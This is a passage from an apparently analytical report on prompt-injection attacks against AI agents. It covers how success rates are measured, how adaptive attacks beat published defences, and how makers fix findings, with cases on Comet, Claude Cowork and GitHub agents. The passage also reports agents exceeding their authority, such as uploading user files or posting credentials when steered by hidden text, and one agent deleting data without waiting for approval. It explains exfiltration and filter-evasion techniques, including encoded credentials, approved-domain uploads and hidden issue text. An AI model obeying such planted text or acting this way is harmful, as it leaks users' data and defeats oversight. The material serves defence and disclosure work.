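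Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it grades. AI developers sponsored its competition, and it built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia still came last, which suggests that the partnership did not earn it favourable treatment. Anthropic's models came "close behind" Google's in the tracker, although Anthropic had reported 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. Either the tracker's figures exclude Opus 5 or the test conditions changed, so ranking the July and late-2026 figures together would be a mistake.

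Some security companies report far higher rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models for the company Alice on 147 scenarios set in ordinary workplaces, and found that every frontier model failed in most of them. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, and that it is the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for that model contradicts the second claim, unless PromptArmor means something narrower.

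Security companies have a commercial interest in high attack success rates and model developers in low ones, but both kinds of number may be correct. A benchmark of scenarios chosen because they are hard will produce high rates, and averaging over thousands of mediocre attacks will produce low ones. This effect can be large. In the competition, no model had a rate above 8.5% across the original attempts. The organisers then reran a selection of attacks that had each already beaten at least one model, and 53% of them succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model.

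### Defences that passed a fixed test

The largest gaps in attack success rates appear when attackers can study a defence and revise their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

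The automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes some attacks, runs them, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In some cases another language model rewrote the attacks, and in others the attacking model learned from the scores. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the request didn't stop this attack, because the model already treated the malicious actions as part of carrying out the request.

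Filters meant to detect hostile text did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers can't. Such knowledge made the clearest difference against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker did.

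The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A maker that relies only on automated testing could therefore miss attacks that a person would find, at least with the tools of 2025.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, and didn't try to measure how much effort it would take. Their 90% success rate therefore doesn't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They also tested each defence mostly by itself, whereas a product may have several, plus limits on what the agent can do. Still, the study is strong evidence against accepting a near-zero rate from a fixed set of attacks, because a defence designed with known attacks in mind will tend to do well on them.

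Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. On the indirect injection benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. The environments differ, so the attacker's ability to adapt may not explain the whole gap.

### Why more successful attacks can give a weaker defence

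Developers also use successful attacks as training material, which makes a large collection look valuable. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

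The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then tried three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. They judged each copy by its worst result. The copy trained on the larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on the smaller one.

He and colleagues think this happened partly because many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording or by the unpredictability of the text, so a tool can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Wording sometimes matters, as the misspelled warning in the Comet audit showed, but training a model on thousands of variations of one trick may teach it to resist little beyond that trick.

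To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. They then scored how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. The score stopped improving early for both tools, even as the collections grew, so this may not fully explain why one tool gave a worse defence than the other.

A third collection helps to separate the effects of quantity and variety. It came from the researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. The tool produced 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other two, and the model trained on them in the same way failed in only 8 of 40 cases. Large collections therefore aren't harmful in themselves, but the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them.

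The comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer is small, covering two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and two training methods. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but apart from one result of 19 tasks against 11, the differences were one or two tasks. Even for that result, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from about zero to 41 percentage points. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks because, as Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model.

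The researchers' claims for their own defence need similar caution. Against three models trained with their full method, adaptive attacks by a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 0 to 10% of the 40 tasks, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The same attacks succeeded in at most 12.5% of tasks against an 8-billion-parameter model with an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. Yet Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time with their stronger search. The two teams may have used different versions and certainly chose their tasks differently, but 10% still may not be the most a determined attacker could achieve against the new defence.

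### What a report must state

Testers who report an attack success rate should first say whether it counts attempts or tasks, and which stage of the attack counts as success. They should also give the total number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, and the number of distinct techniques they tried, and say whether they revised their attacks after failures.

An attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knew. A tester who can see the tool list, the conversation or a filter's score has an easier job than a stranger who can only send the assistant an email. A high rate from such a tester may overstate the immediate danger, while a low rate is more reassuring than it would be from a tester without that information.

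The report must also name the exact model version and the product's settings, including which connectors and approval steps were on, because settings can change the result. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that when the networking company Cisco attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast over several turns of conversation, it succeeded 88% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and roughly half as often with it on. Those attacks came from the user, so they were closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection, but there is no reason to expect settings to matter less when the attacker is someone other than the user.

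Finally, an attack success rate gives every success the same weight. In the public competition, hiding an email about a contract deadline counted as much as planting a back door in a company's code. A report should therefore give the severity of each successful attack, or at least separate rates for serious and minor harm.

For the invented test at Alder and Birch, a usable result might cover one named version of the assistant, with approval required for outgoing mail. Testers who could see the tool list but not the code made 40 attempts on each of 25 tasks, revising their attacks as they went. Six of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, across three tasks. Two of those tasks sent a customer record to an outside mailbox, and the third produced an unwanted draft. A reader can calculate that 0.6% of attempts succeeded, that attacks succeeded on 12% of tasks within 40 attempts, and that 8% of tasks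 ended in theft. Alder's engineers could also repeat the test under the same conditions after changing the product.

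## When a finding counts as fixed

In the invented test at Alder and Birch, a false item on a shared checklist led the assistant to email a customer's contract value to an outsider. The assistant's maker could block the text of that item, make the model or a filter better at resisting such text, enforce a rule outside the model, or remove the assistant's ability to send email. The maker could call any of these a fix, but they differ widely in which attacks they stop and how much they inconvenience users.

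### Four responses to one finding

Blocking the text is the quickest response. The maker adds the item's wording to a list, and the harness discards any document that contains that wording. Users lose almost nothing, because few legitimate checklists include the same sentence, but the attacker can reword the item to avoid the block.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much rewording injections helps an attacker. The researchers, several of them at Perplexity, took injections found mostly on real websites and tested them on 1,024 tasks, with agents built on seven models. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. A program then revised each failed injection based on what the agent had done, making up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95% against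 the other five. Repeated attempts explain part of the rise, but 64 independent attempts at GPT-5.5's original rate of 0.49% would succeed on only about 27% of tasks, so the rewording must have helped too.

Training the model on similar attacks covers many wordings at once. So does a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a text contains an injection, but it also flags some harmless text. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages and, judging by its accuracy, missed 3 to 4% of hostile ones. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4 to 5% but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks. The researchers' own small text detector, which had trained on pages from the same collection, did better than both when it read a page's HTML, the code behind it, wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless pages and missing about 2% of attacks.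 On two other text versions of the pages, it wrongly flagged 6 to 7% and missed 6 to 8%.

False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where harmless pages far outnumber hostile ones. Chen and colleagues built their collection from about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged in a deployed browser agent, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. They removed duplicates and had three models vote on the rest, which left 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, about nine in ten of its flags would have been on pages without a working injection. Its operators may have set it to flag anything doubtful, so users didn't necessarily see that many warnings.

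A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate check can therefore catch some attacks that the agent follows.

A rule outside the model could make the mail connector refuse to send anything from the customer database to an address that Alder hasn't approved. The refusal wouldn't depend on how the attack was worded or whether it fooled the model. After an internal exercise in which Claude sent stored credentials to an outside address, Anthropic similarly concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have prevented this. The drawback for Alder is that someone has to approve each new customer's address before the assistant can write to it.

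Removing an agent's ability to send email prevents all theft by that route, as well as accidental emails. It also sacrifices the most usefulness, since many people connect a mailbox because they want help with replies. Some makers offer partial versions. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials and so has much less to leak. Rules and removals can overlap. For example, a rule in the code against opening local files also takes that ability away from the agent.

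### How rules outside the model work

Pidathala recommends treating everything the model writes as a proposal, which separate software allows, refuses or refers to the user. He bases this on Straiker's test of Wingman, but he doesn't say in his post how well each control performed.

The control layer first needs a record of where content came from. When the checklist reaches Alder's assistant, the harness labels it as written by an outsider. If the assistant follows a link in the checklist, the linked page should get the same label, and so should any attachment, downloaded file or copied text. Otherwise, an attacker can avoid the label by moving the hostile instructions to a linked page or attachment.

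The harness has to store the label somewhere the attacker can't write. An attacker can easily imitate a label inside the text, as the Comet audit's fake system messages showed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training can't guarantee a separation between commands and data unless the system records provenance outside the model's token stream, in an unforgeable form.

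Labels become hard to maintain when the model writes something new. Once the assistant has read the checklist and the customer record together, nobody can tell which words of its draft the checklist influenced. The cautious approach is to label everything the model writes from then on. But if the assistant had read forty emails, all its later work would carry an outsider's label, and a strict rule would stop it from doing much.

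CaMeL, a research design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, handles this by turning the user's request into a short program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules at every step. The design should work better for "send Priya the notes" than for "do whatever this document requires", because in the second case the steps have to come from the document.

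Anthropic warns that a label can also be lost when a maker has one agent read risky web pages and pass a summary to the main agent. If the main agent's software treats the summary as trusted because it came from inside the product, it also trusts anything an attacker got into the summary.

The control layer then compares where data came from with where it is going. For Maya's request about Thursday's meeting, it might allow customer data to reach her screen but not an outside mailbox. However, an approved destination may allow more than whoever wrote the rule realised. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outsider showed that a malicious file could contain instructions and the attacker's access key for that service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account,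 and the upload passed the network check because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats approving an address as approving every function an agent can reach there.

Some flows are ambiguous. An email to a new supplier, for example, may be what the user wants or what an attacker wants. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes fixed rules for unambiguous cases and a slower analysis of meaning for actions that depend on context or intent. If a model does that analysis, the decision is again subject to the model's errors.

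A maker can leave such cases to the user. Pidathala wants the user to confirm before an agent sends external messages, posts publicly, grants permissions, makes destructive changes, or creates scheduled tasks. But Anthropic says Claude Code's users paid less attention to permission requests as the requests multiplied. They approved about 93% of them, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic later confined the agent to a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it could work freely on permitted files with no network access by default. This cut the number of requests by 84%.

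Even a user who reads a confirmation request can be misled, because an attacker who can steer the model can also influence its description of the action. The screen should therefore show the actual recipient and data from the tool call. The Frontier Model Forum worries that some confirmations create only an "illusion of oversight".

Confirmations can also come too late. In one of Zenity's attacks on Comet, the browser displayed a warning only after the data had left. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but in three reported vulnerabilities, code ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, this happened because the program read a settings file in the folder as it started. Anthropic's fix was to ignore such files until the user accepts.

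Scheduled tasks need a check at creation and another at each run, because the content they read arrives after they are set up. Suppose Maya has approved a Monday task that summarises suppliers' emails and writes only to her. If one of those emails leads the assistant to try writing to someone else, the control layer refuses or holds the message until Maya returns, so she may find a legitimate job half finished. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them straight afterwards is safer, but fits badly with recurring work such as a daily calendar update.

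### The argument that injection cannot be fixed

Many security researchers doubt that prompt injection can ever be called fixed, because a model reads commands and data in the same stream of text. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier (2025) calls the problem a fundamental property of current language models. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to a US government request for information, Perplexity also acknowledges that models can't reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data.

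Training only changes the odds that an attack succeeds. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), if the separation is merely probabilistic, an attacker can use an automated search to find the cases where it fails. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) says detection likewise lowers the chance of success without eliminating any class of attack, and argues that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

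*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay that also makes a case for open publication, argues that no finding is ever fixed, because blocking one prompt does little when another will surface, often on the same day. The essay compares prompts to malware. Nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, or claims that malware is "fixed" because one sample is on a blocklist.

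The evidence for the first three steps is strong, and the results of Chen and colleagues add to it. The last step doesn't follow, because it depends on what the testers found. If they reported that a certain text makes the assistant obey a stranger, an attacker can probably defeat any patch by rewording the text. If they reported that a stranger's document can cause customer data to reach an unapproved address, a rule that blocks that flow fixes it, whatever the model outputs. The essay's position that disclosures should concern an agent's architecture and not a specific prompt is nearly a concession of this point. Its comparison with malware also supports the distinction, since Microsoft patches the vulnerabilities that viruses use rather than the viruses themselves.

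Ordinary computers once had a similar problem because they keep programs and data in the same memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how operating systems fixed it by marking an area of memory as either writable or executable, so attackers can't run what they write there. No one has an equivalent for the words inside a model's input, so the paper recommends labels and policy checks outside the model, combined with isolation.

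Rules of this kind can contain mistakes, as Anthropic's list of approved addresses did. They also protect only the flows they cover, so an attacker who can still steer the model may try one they don't cover. Based on case studies, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that separating instructions from data, limiting privileges and controlling information flow would eliminate a large fraction of attacks. It also lists unsolved research problems that stand in the way.

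Some attacks also cause harm through the same data flow the user asked for. For example, a hostile email can make the assistant leave a fraud warning out of an inbox summary. The data still goes from the inbox to the user, as it should, so blocking that flow would mean removing the summary feature. For such findings, a maker can truthfully say that it has reduced the attack's success rate, and give the rates before and after, but not that it has fixed the problem.

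### Comet after its launch

Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows how different these two kinds of finding can be. Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025, before its launch. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a flaw that they reported on 25 July. Both work for Brave, which had something to gain from the story because it makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, but their account is specific enough to check.

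The attack began with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's Gmail, then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

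Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix on 27 July. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. In its timeline entry for 13 August, Brave wrote that the flaw "appears to be patched", and it published its post a week later. Brave later updated the post to say that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. The update gives no date for a final fix.

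*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes instructions hidden in an image as faint text, which got past checks designed for ordinary text. Willison remarked that the post left it unclear whether anyone had mitigated the flaw. In *Perplexing* (2025), the security firm ActiveFence says Perplexity raised the classification of the firm's finding, which also involved hidden prompts, after first assessing it as less serious.

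Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asked Comet to accept a meeting, the calendar invitation led it to an outside website. Instructions there led it to open files on the user's computer and send their contents out in a web address. Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent from opening local file addresses. The Decoder reports that the researchers praised this choice because the language model no longer decided whether to allow access. The first version of the block missed a variant address that displays a file's source.

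| Finding | Reported | First repair | Result of retesting | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Reddit comment | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Incomplete on 28 July | Not fully mitigated, reported again |
| Faint text in a screenshot | 1 October 2025 | No date given | No result given | Published 21 October 2025 |
| Calendar invitation to local files | 22 October 2025 | Block on local file addresses | Bypass found 27 January 2026 | Second patch 11 February, confirmed 13 February 2026 |

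The dates of the bypass and the second patch come from VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, which attributes them to Zenity.

In both cases with a recorded retest, the first patch failed. In one, Zenity identified exactly which address format the file block had missed, so Perplexity could add it. The block may miss other formats, but a browser recognises a limited number of them. The other case involved a comment on Reddit, which an attacker can phrase in unlimited ways.

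The attack Brave found in the summer closely resembled the ones Trail of Bits had demonstrated in the April audit. A user asked for a summary, the page redirected the assistant, and the assistant read Gmail through the user's open session. So whatever Perplexity changed before launch hadn't stopped hostile pages from steering the assistant into a user's mail.

The auditors had reported the same pattern three months before Brave's July attack, so the attack doesn't show that they missed the problem. It also doesn't show that their five exploits still worked in July. Perplexity may have blocked those attacks and left the wider pattern open, or a change to the product after the audit may have reopened it. Brave's attack also differed from the auditors' exploits, in that its text sat on a site the attacker didn't own and the stolen data left through a public reply. Rerunning the April exploits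 on the July version would have helped to separate these explanations, but neither Trail of Bits nor Brave reports doing so.

Li and colleagues describe several layers in Perplexity's later defences: filters on what the model reads, training of the model itself, sandboxes, and fixed rules for actions with serious consequences. The company has also helped develop detectors, including one for screenshots. In tests by Chen and colleagues, that detector wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless screenshots and missed about 7% of attacks. It would make Brave's second attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep changing the image may still get past it.

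### Retesting and regression tests

In a retest, the people who found a flaw attack the repaired product again. Pidathala also recommends turning every confirmed finding into a regression test that engineers rerun after each later change. Trail of Bits advises makers to build a library of injection techniques and run it regularly.

Replaying the original text isn't enough to show that a finding is fixed, because the maker may have blocked only that text. Zenity got around the file block by trying a different route to the same files. A useful retest therefore checks for the same harm while varying the wording, where the text appears, and the path to the harm.

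Testers also need to repeat the attack, since a model's behaviour varies from run to run. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If it used to work one time in ten, testers need 33 failures in a row to be about as sure that something has changed.

A rule enforced outside the model is easier to test. Engineers can leave the model out and send the forbidden tool call directly to the control layer. If the layer is meant to stop customer data from reaching a Birch address, it should refuse every time, and a single call that gets through shows that the rule is broken. Engineers should still run the whole attack, in case the product can reach the mailbox by a path that skips the layer.

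A repaired finding can come back when something else changes. A new model may follow text that the old one ignored. A new connector adds destinations that nobody considered when writing the rules, which is a good reason to list the permitted flows and refuse the rest. Shortening the standing instructions may remove a sentence that discouraged an attack. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can also change the tool's behavior after the user has approved it, without the agent's maker changing anything.

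Even a change that seems unrelated to security can make attacks harder to detect. Chen and colleagues gave classifiers the same pages as HTML and as Markdown, a simpler text format. For three types of attack, including attempts to give the agent a new role, detection rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower in Markdown, although the pages still contained the full injection. For blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, the drop was only 4 points. An engineer who switched formats to save computing costs could weaken a filter considerably, and a regression test that contained only blunt commands might barely show it.

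### Google Workspace's continuous programme

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes defending Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other Workspace apps as ongoing work, and says a company can't solve indirect prompt injection and move on. Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public disclosures. It also invites some researchers to attack features before their release.

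Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, classify it by technique and harm, and assign it to an owner. A tool called Simula then generates variants of it. Google uses some of these to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. It also revises the instructions for the language models that act as filters, and trains Gemini itself to ignore commands embedded in data.

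Retraining takes time, so Google has faster methods for urgent cases. Its engineers can change the settings of a central policy engine that controls user confirmations, URL sanitization, and which tools an agent may use in sequence. They can also block text that matches a pattern. Gavish calls such blocks "point fixes", and they make sense as a temporary measure while Google prepares a broader fix.

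Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks through the actual apps with the defence on and then off, which is a sound way to find out what it contributes. Gavish says Gemini's training has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell by how much. The variants also descend from attacks that Google already knows. Success against variants kept out of training shows that a defence works against new versions of known attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the defence would work against a new kind of attack.

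Gavish doesn't say when Google closes an entry in its catalogue. The comparison with the defence on and off would provide much of the evidence for deciding this. If a rule blocks the harmful flow, Google could close the entry for the versions it has tested and keep the attack as a regression test. If the only defence is a pattern block or retraining, the entry should stay open and show the attack's latest measured success rate.

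## Which agent failures count as vulnerabilities

Before Google's staff classify a new attack by technique and harm, someone has to decide whether the report describes a security problem. That decision affects which team reads the report, whether the researcher gets paid, and whether users hear about the problem.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines several terms that people often treat as synonyms. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy about an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is the broadest term, because a flaw requires neither an attacker nor any harm so far. An incident is a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

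Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" and "hazard" in the same words, but safety engineers talk about hazards, while security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software. In security work, "vulnerability" usually implies an attacker, and bounty programmes use it that way.

Summer Yue's case shows why the attacker matters. An agent that can lose the instruction to wait for approval is a hazard, and the deletion she reported was an incident. But nobody had attacked her, so a security team could reasonably have passed her report to someone else. In the test at Alder and Birch, the route from a stranger's checklist to an outside mailbox was a vulnerability, but it caused no incident because the customer was fictional.

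Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of features that should stay on, with protections against misuse. The checklist attack fits both descriptions, because the assistant is meant to read shared documents, but doing so should not give strangers customer data. A maker that classifies the attack as an abuse risk has a reason to announce nothing, since there may be no single fix to announce.

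Labels also affect how AI failures are publicly recorded. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) describes a flaw that, for more than five months, could have let attackers steal credentials and source code. The summary mentions no theft, so the case is a hazard under Longpre and colleagues' definitions.

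### What the main programmes accept

In its severity rules for AI systems, Microsoft ranks prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An attack that requires no action from the victim is Critical if it takes the victim's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf. If the victim has to click at least once, the attack is Important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its hidden prompt is out of scope.

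It's unclear whether an attack counts as "zero-click" if it depends on an ordinary request such as "summarise my inbox". Radware used the term for ZombieAgent, which depended on such a request. The classification can change a bounty by thousands of dollars. In May 2026, Microsoft offered $2,000 to $8,000 for attacks of this kind on its consumer Copilot at the highest severity, depending on the quality of the report, and $1,250 to $4,000 at the next level down. At the third level, the consumer programme paid $250 to $1,000, but Microsoft paid nothing for the same kind of finding in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. Microsoft had extended the consumer programme to moderate-severity cases in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025).

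Google opened a reward programme for AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Most of the attacks researchers have published are thefts, the category with the lower maximum reward.

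A single Google panel now judges each report under both the security and the abuse rules and pays the higher reward. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in the programme, and sends content violations elsewhere. Google (2023) earlier excluded problems it already knew about and harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible.

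OpenAI (2026) runs two public programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as access to data beyond a user's permissions. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, covers abuse and safety problems, including prompt injection by third parties, even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. To qualify as prompt injection, the attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and staff may move a report from one programme to the other.

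Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies. Longpre and colleagues list the channel's scope only as vulnerabilities. Anthropic has accepted prompt injection reports there, including one it rated critical while saying the product was never meant to withstand such attacks.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all look for a victim other than the reporter, and for some effect on that person's data, account or surroundings. They treat repeatability differently. OpenAI accepts a report only if the attack works at least 50% of the time, while Microsoft considers how easy an attack is to carry out but gives no percentage in its severity rules.

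### Four hard cases

Ordinary software bugs usually behave the same way every time. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit systems that behave probabilistically, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. For instance, an attack that works one time in ten would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who tried it seven times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

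The threshold has a practical purpose, because engineers can't easily investigate an attack they rarely see, or confirm that they have fixed it. However, OpenAI doesn't define what counts as one trial, so it's unclear whether a reporter could plant seven emails and treat them as a single attack. Borderline attacks are also hard to judge from a few runs. If an attack works half the time, a tester who runs it ten times will see fewer than five successes about 38% of the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, could easily have failed such a test. A sensible rule would require reporters to state the success rate they measured and the number of attempts, and would accept a lower rate where the harm is greater.

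Some attacks work only if the user approves a vague request. Microsoft still counts these as vulnerabilities, but ranks them lower because the user has to act. As in Maya's case, the lower ranking seems fair only if the approval screen shows where the data is going.

An agent failure can be a vulnerability even when the attacker uses only permissions the user granted. A user who lets an agent read files and send mail has not given a stranger the right to use those permissions. Microsoft's wording covers this case because it applies when an attacker can act on behalf of another user. A maker that rejected such reports would also have to reject OpenAI's own example of the resignation letter. Broad permissions that an attacker has no way to reach are a hazard rather than a vulnerability, and a report showing only that an agent can read and send mail gives engineers nothing to reproduce.

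Finally, the model may repeat hostile text without taking any action. Microsoft would treat this as a content issue, and OpenAI excludes breaches of content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. This is reasonable because usually nobody has lost anything. But the output itself can be harmful, as when a hotel owner's fake notice led Milliman's assistant to recommend only that hotel. Under Microsoft's rules, a real attack of that kind would probably count as a content issue too. Repeating a secret is also enough to leak it if the software around the model automatically publishes whatever the model writes.

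### Comment and Control

Security researcher Aonan Guan found a leak of this kind in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for security problems. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, a service that automatically starts programs when something happens in a code project on GitHub. Outsiders can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which has a title and a description, or they can file an issue, such as a bug report.

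According to Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026), the tool pasted the title of each pull request directly into the model's prompt. It also let the model use any of Claude Code's tools and gave the model's process all the credentials available to the tool. A hostile title could therefore make the agent run commands, find the project's keys and report them as a "security finding". The tool then posted the finding as a comment, where the attacker could read it. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, adds that the attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the comment.

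By default, GitHub doesn't give a project's secrets to pull requests from an outsider's copy of the project, so the attack on Anthropic's tool would mainly threaten projects with looser settings. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025 and demonstrated it with a harmless command. Lyons reports that Anthropic asked whether the same method could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It blocked one command that listed running processes along with their credentials, and warned in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.

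Guan then tried the pattern on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action read issue titles, descriptions and comments. When the researchers added a fake section of "trusted" content, the agent posted its own access key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because it had three defences outside the model. The first removed secrets from the process in which the agent ran its commands, but the agent could still read them from a related process. The second scanned the agent's work for text that looked like a credential, but simple encoding disguised the credentials. The third was a firewall that blocked unapproved addresses. GitHub itself was approved, so the stolen data left in a file that the agent added to its proposed code change. The hostile text was in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't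 display, so a developer would see only a harmless request and assign it to the agent.

This last attack is a real version of the vague approval. The developer did have to act, but couldn't see what they were approving.

| Product | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Review comment or log | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
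| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Public comment | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
| Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue | File in a proposed code change | $500 | Closed the report, then reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions |

GitHub at first closed the report as merely informative, saying that the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with code from GitHub's product, which showed that the company had tried to keep those secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026 for what it considered a thoughtful submission, but described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

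Guan distinguishes Comment and Control from classic indirect prompt injection because a GitHub workflow can start without a user request. The attack still fits the definition of indirect injection, but it is more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to ask for a summary.

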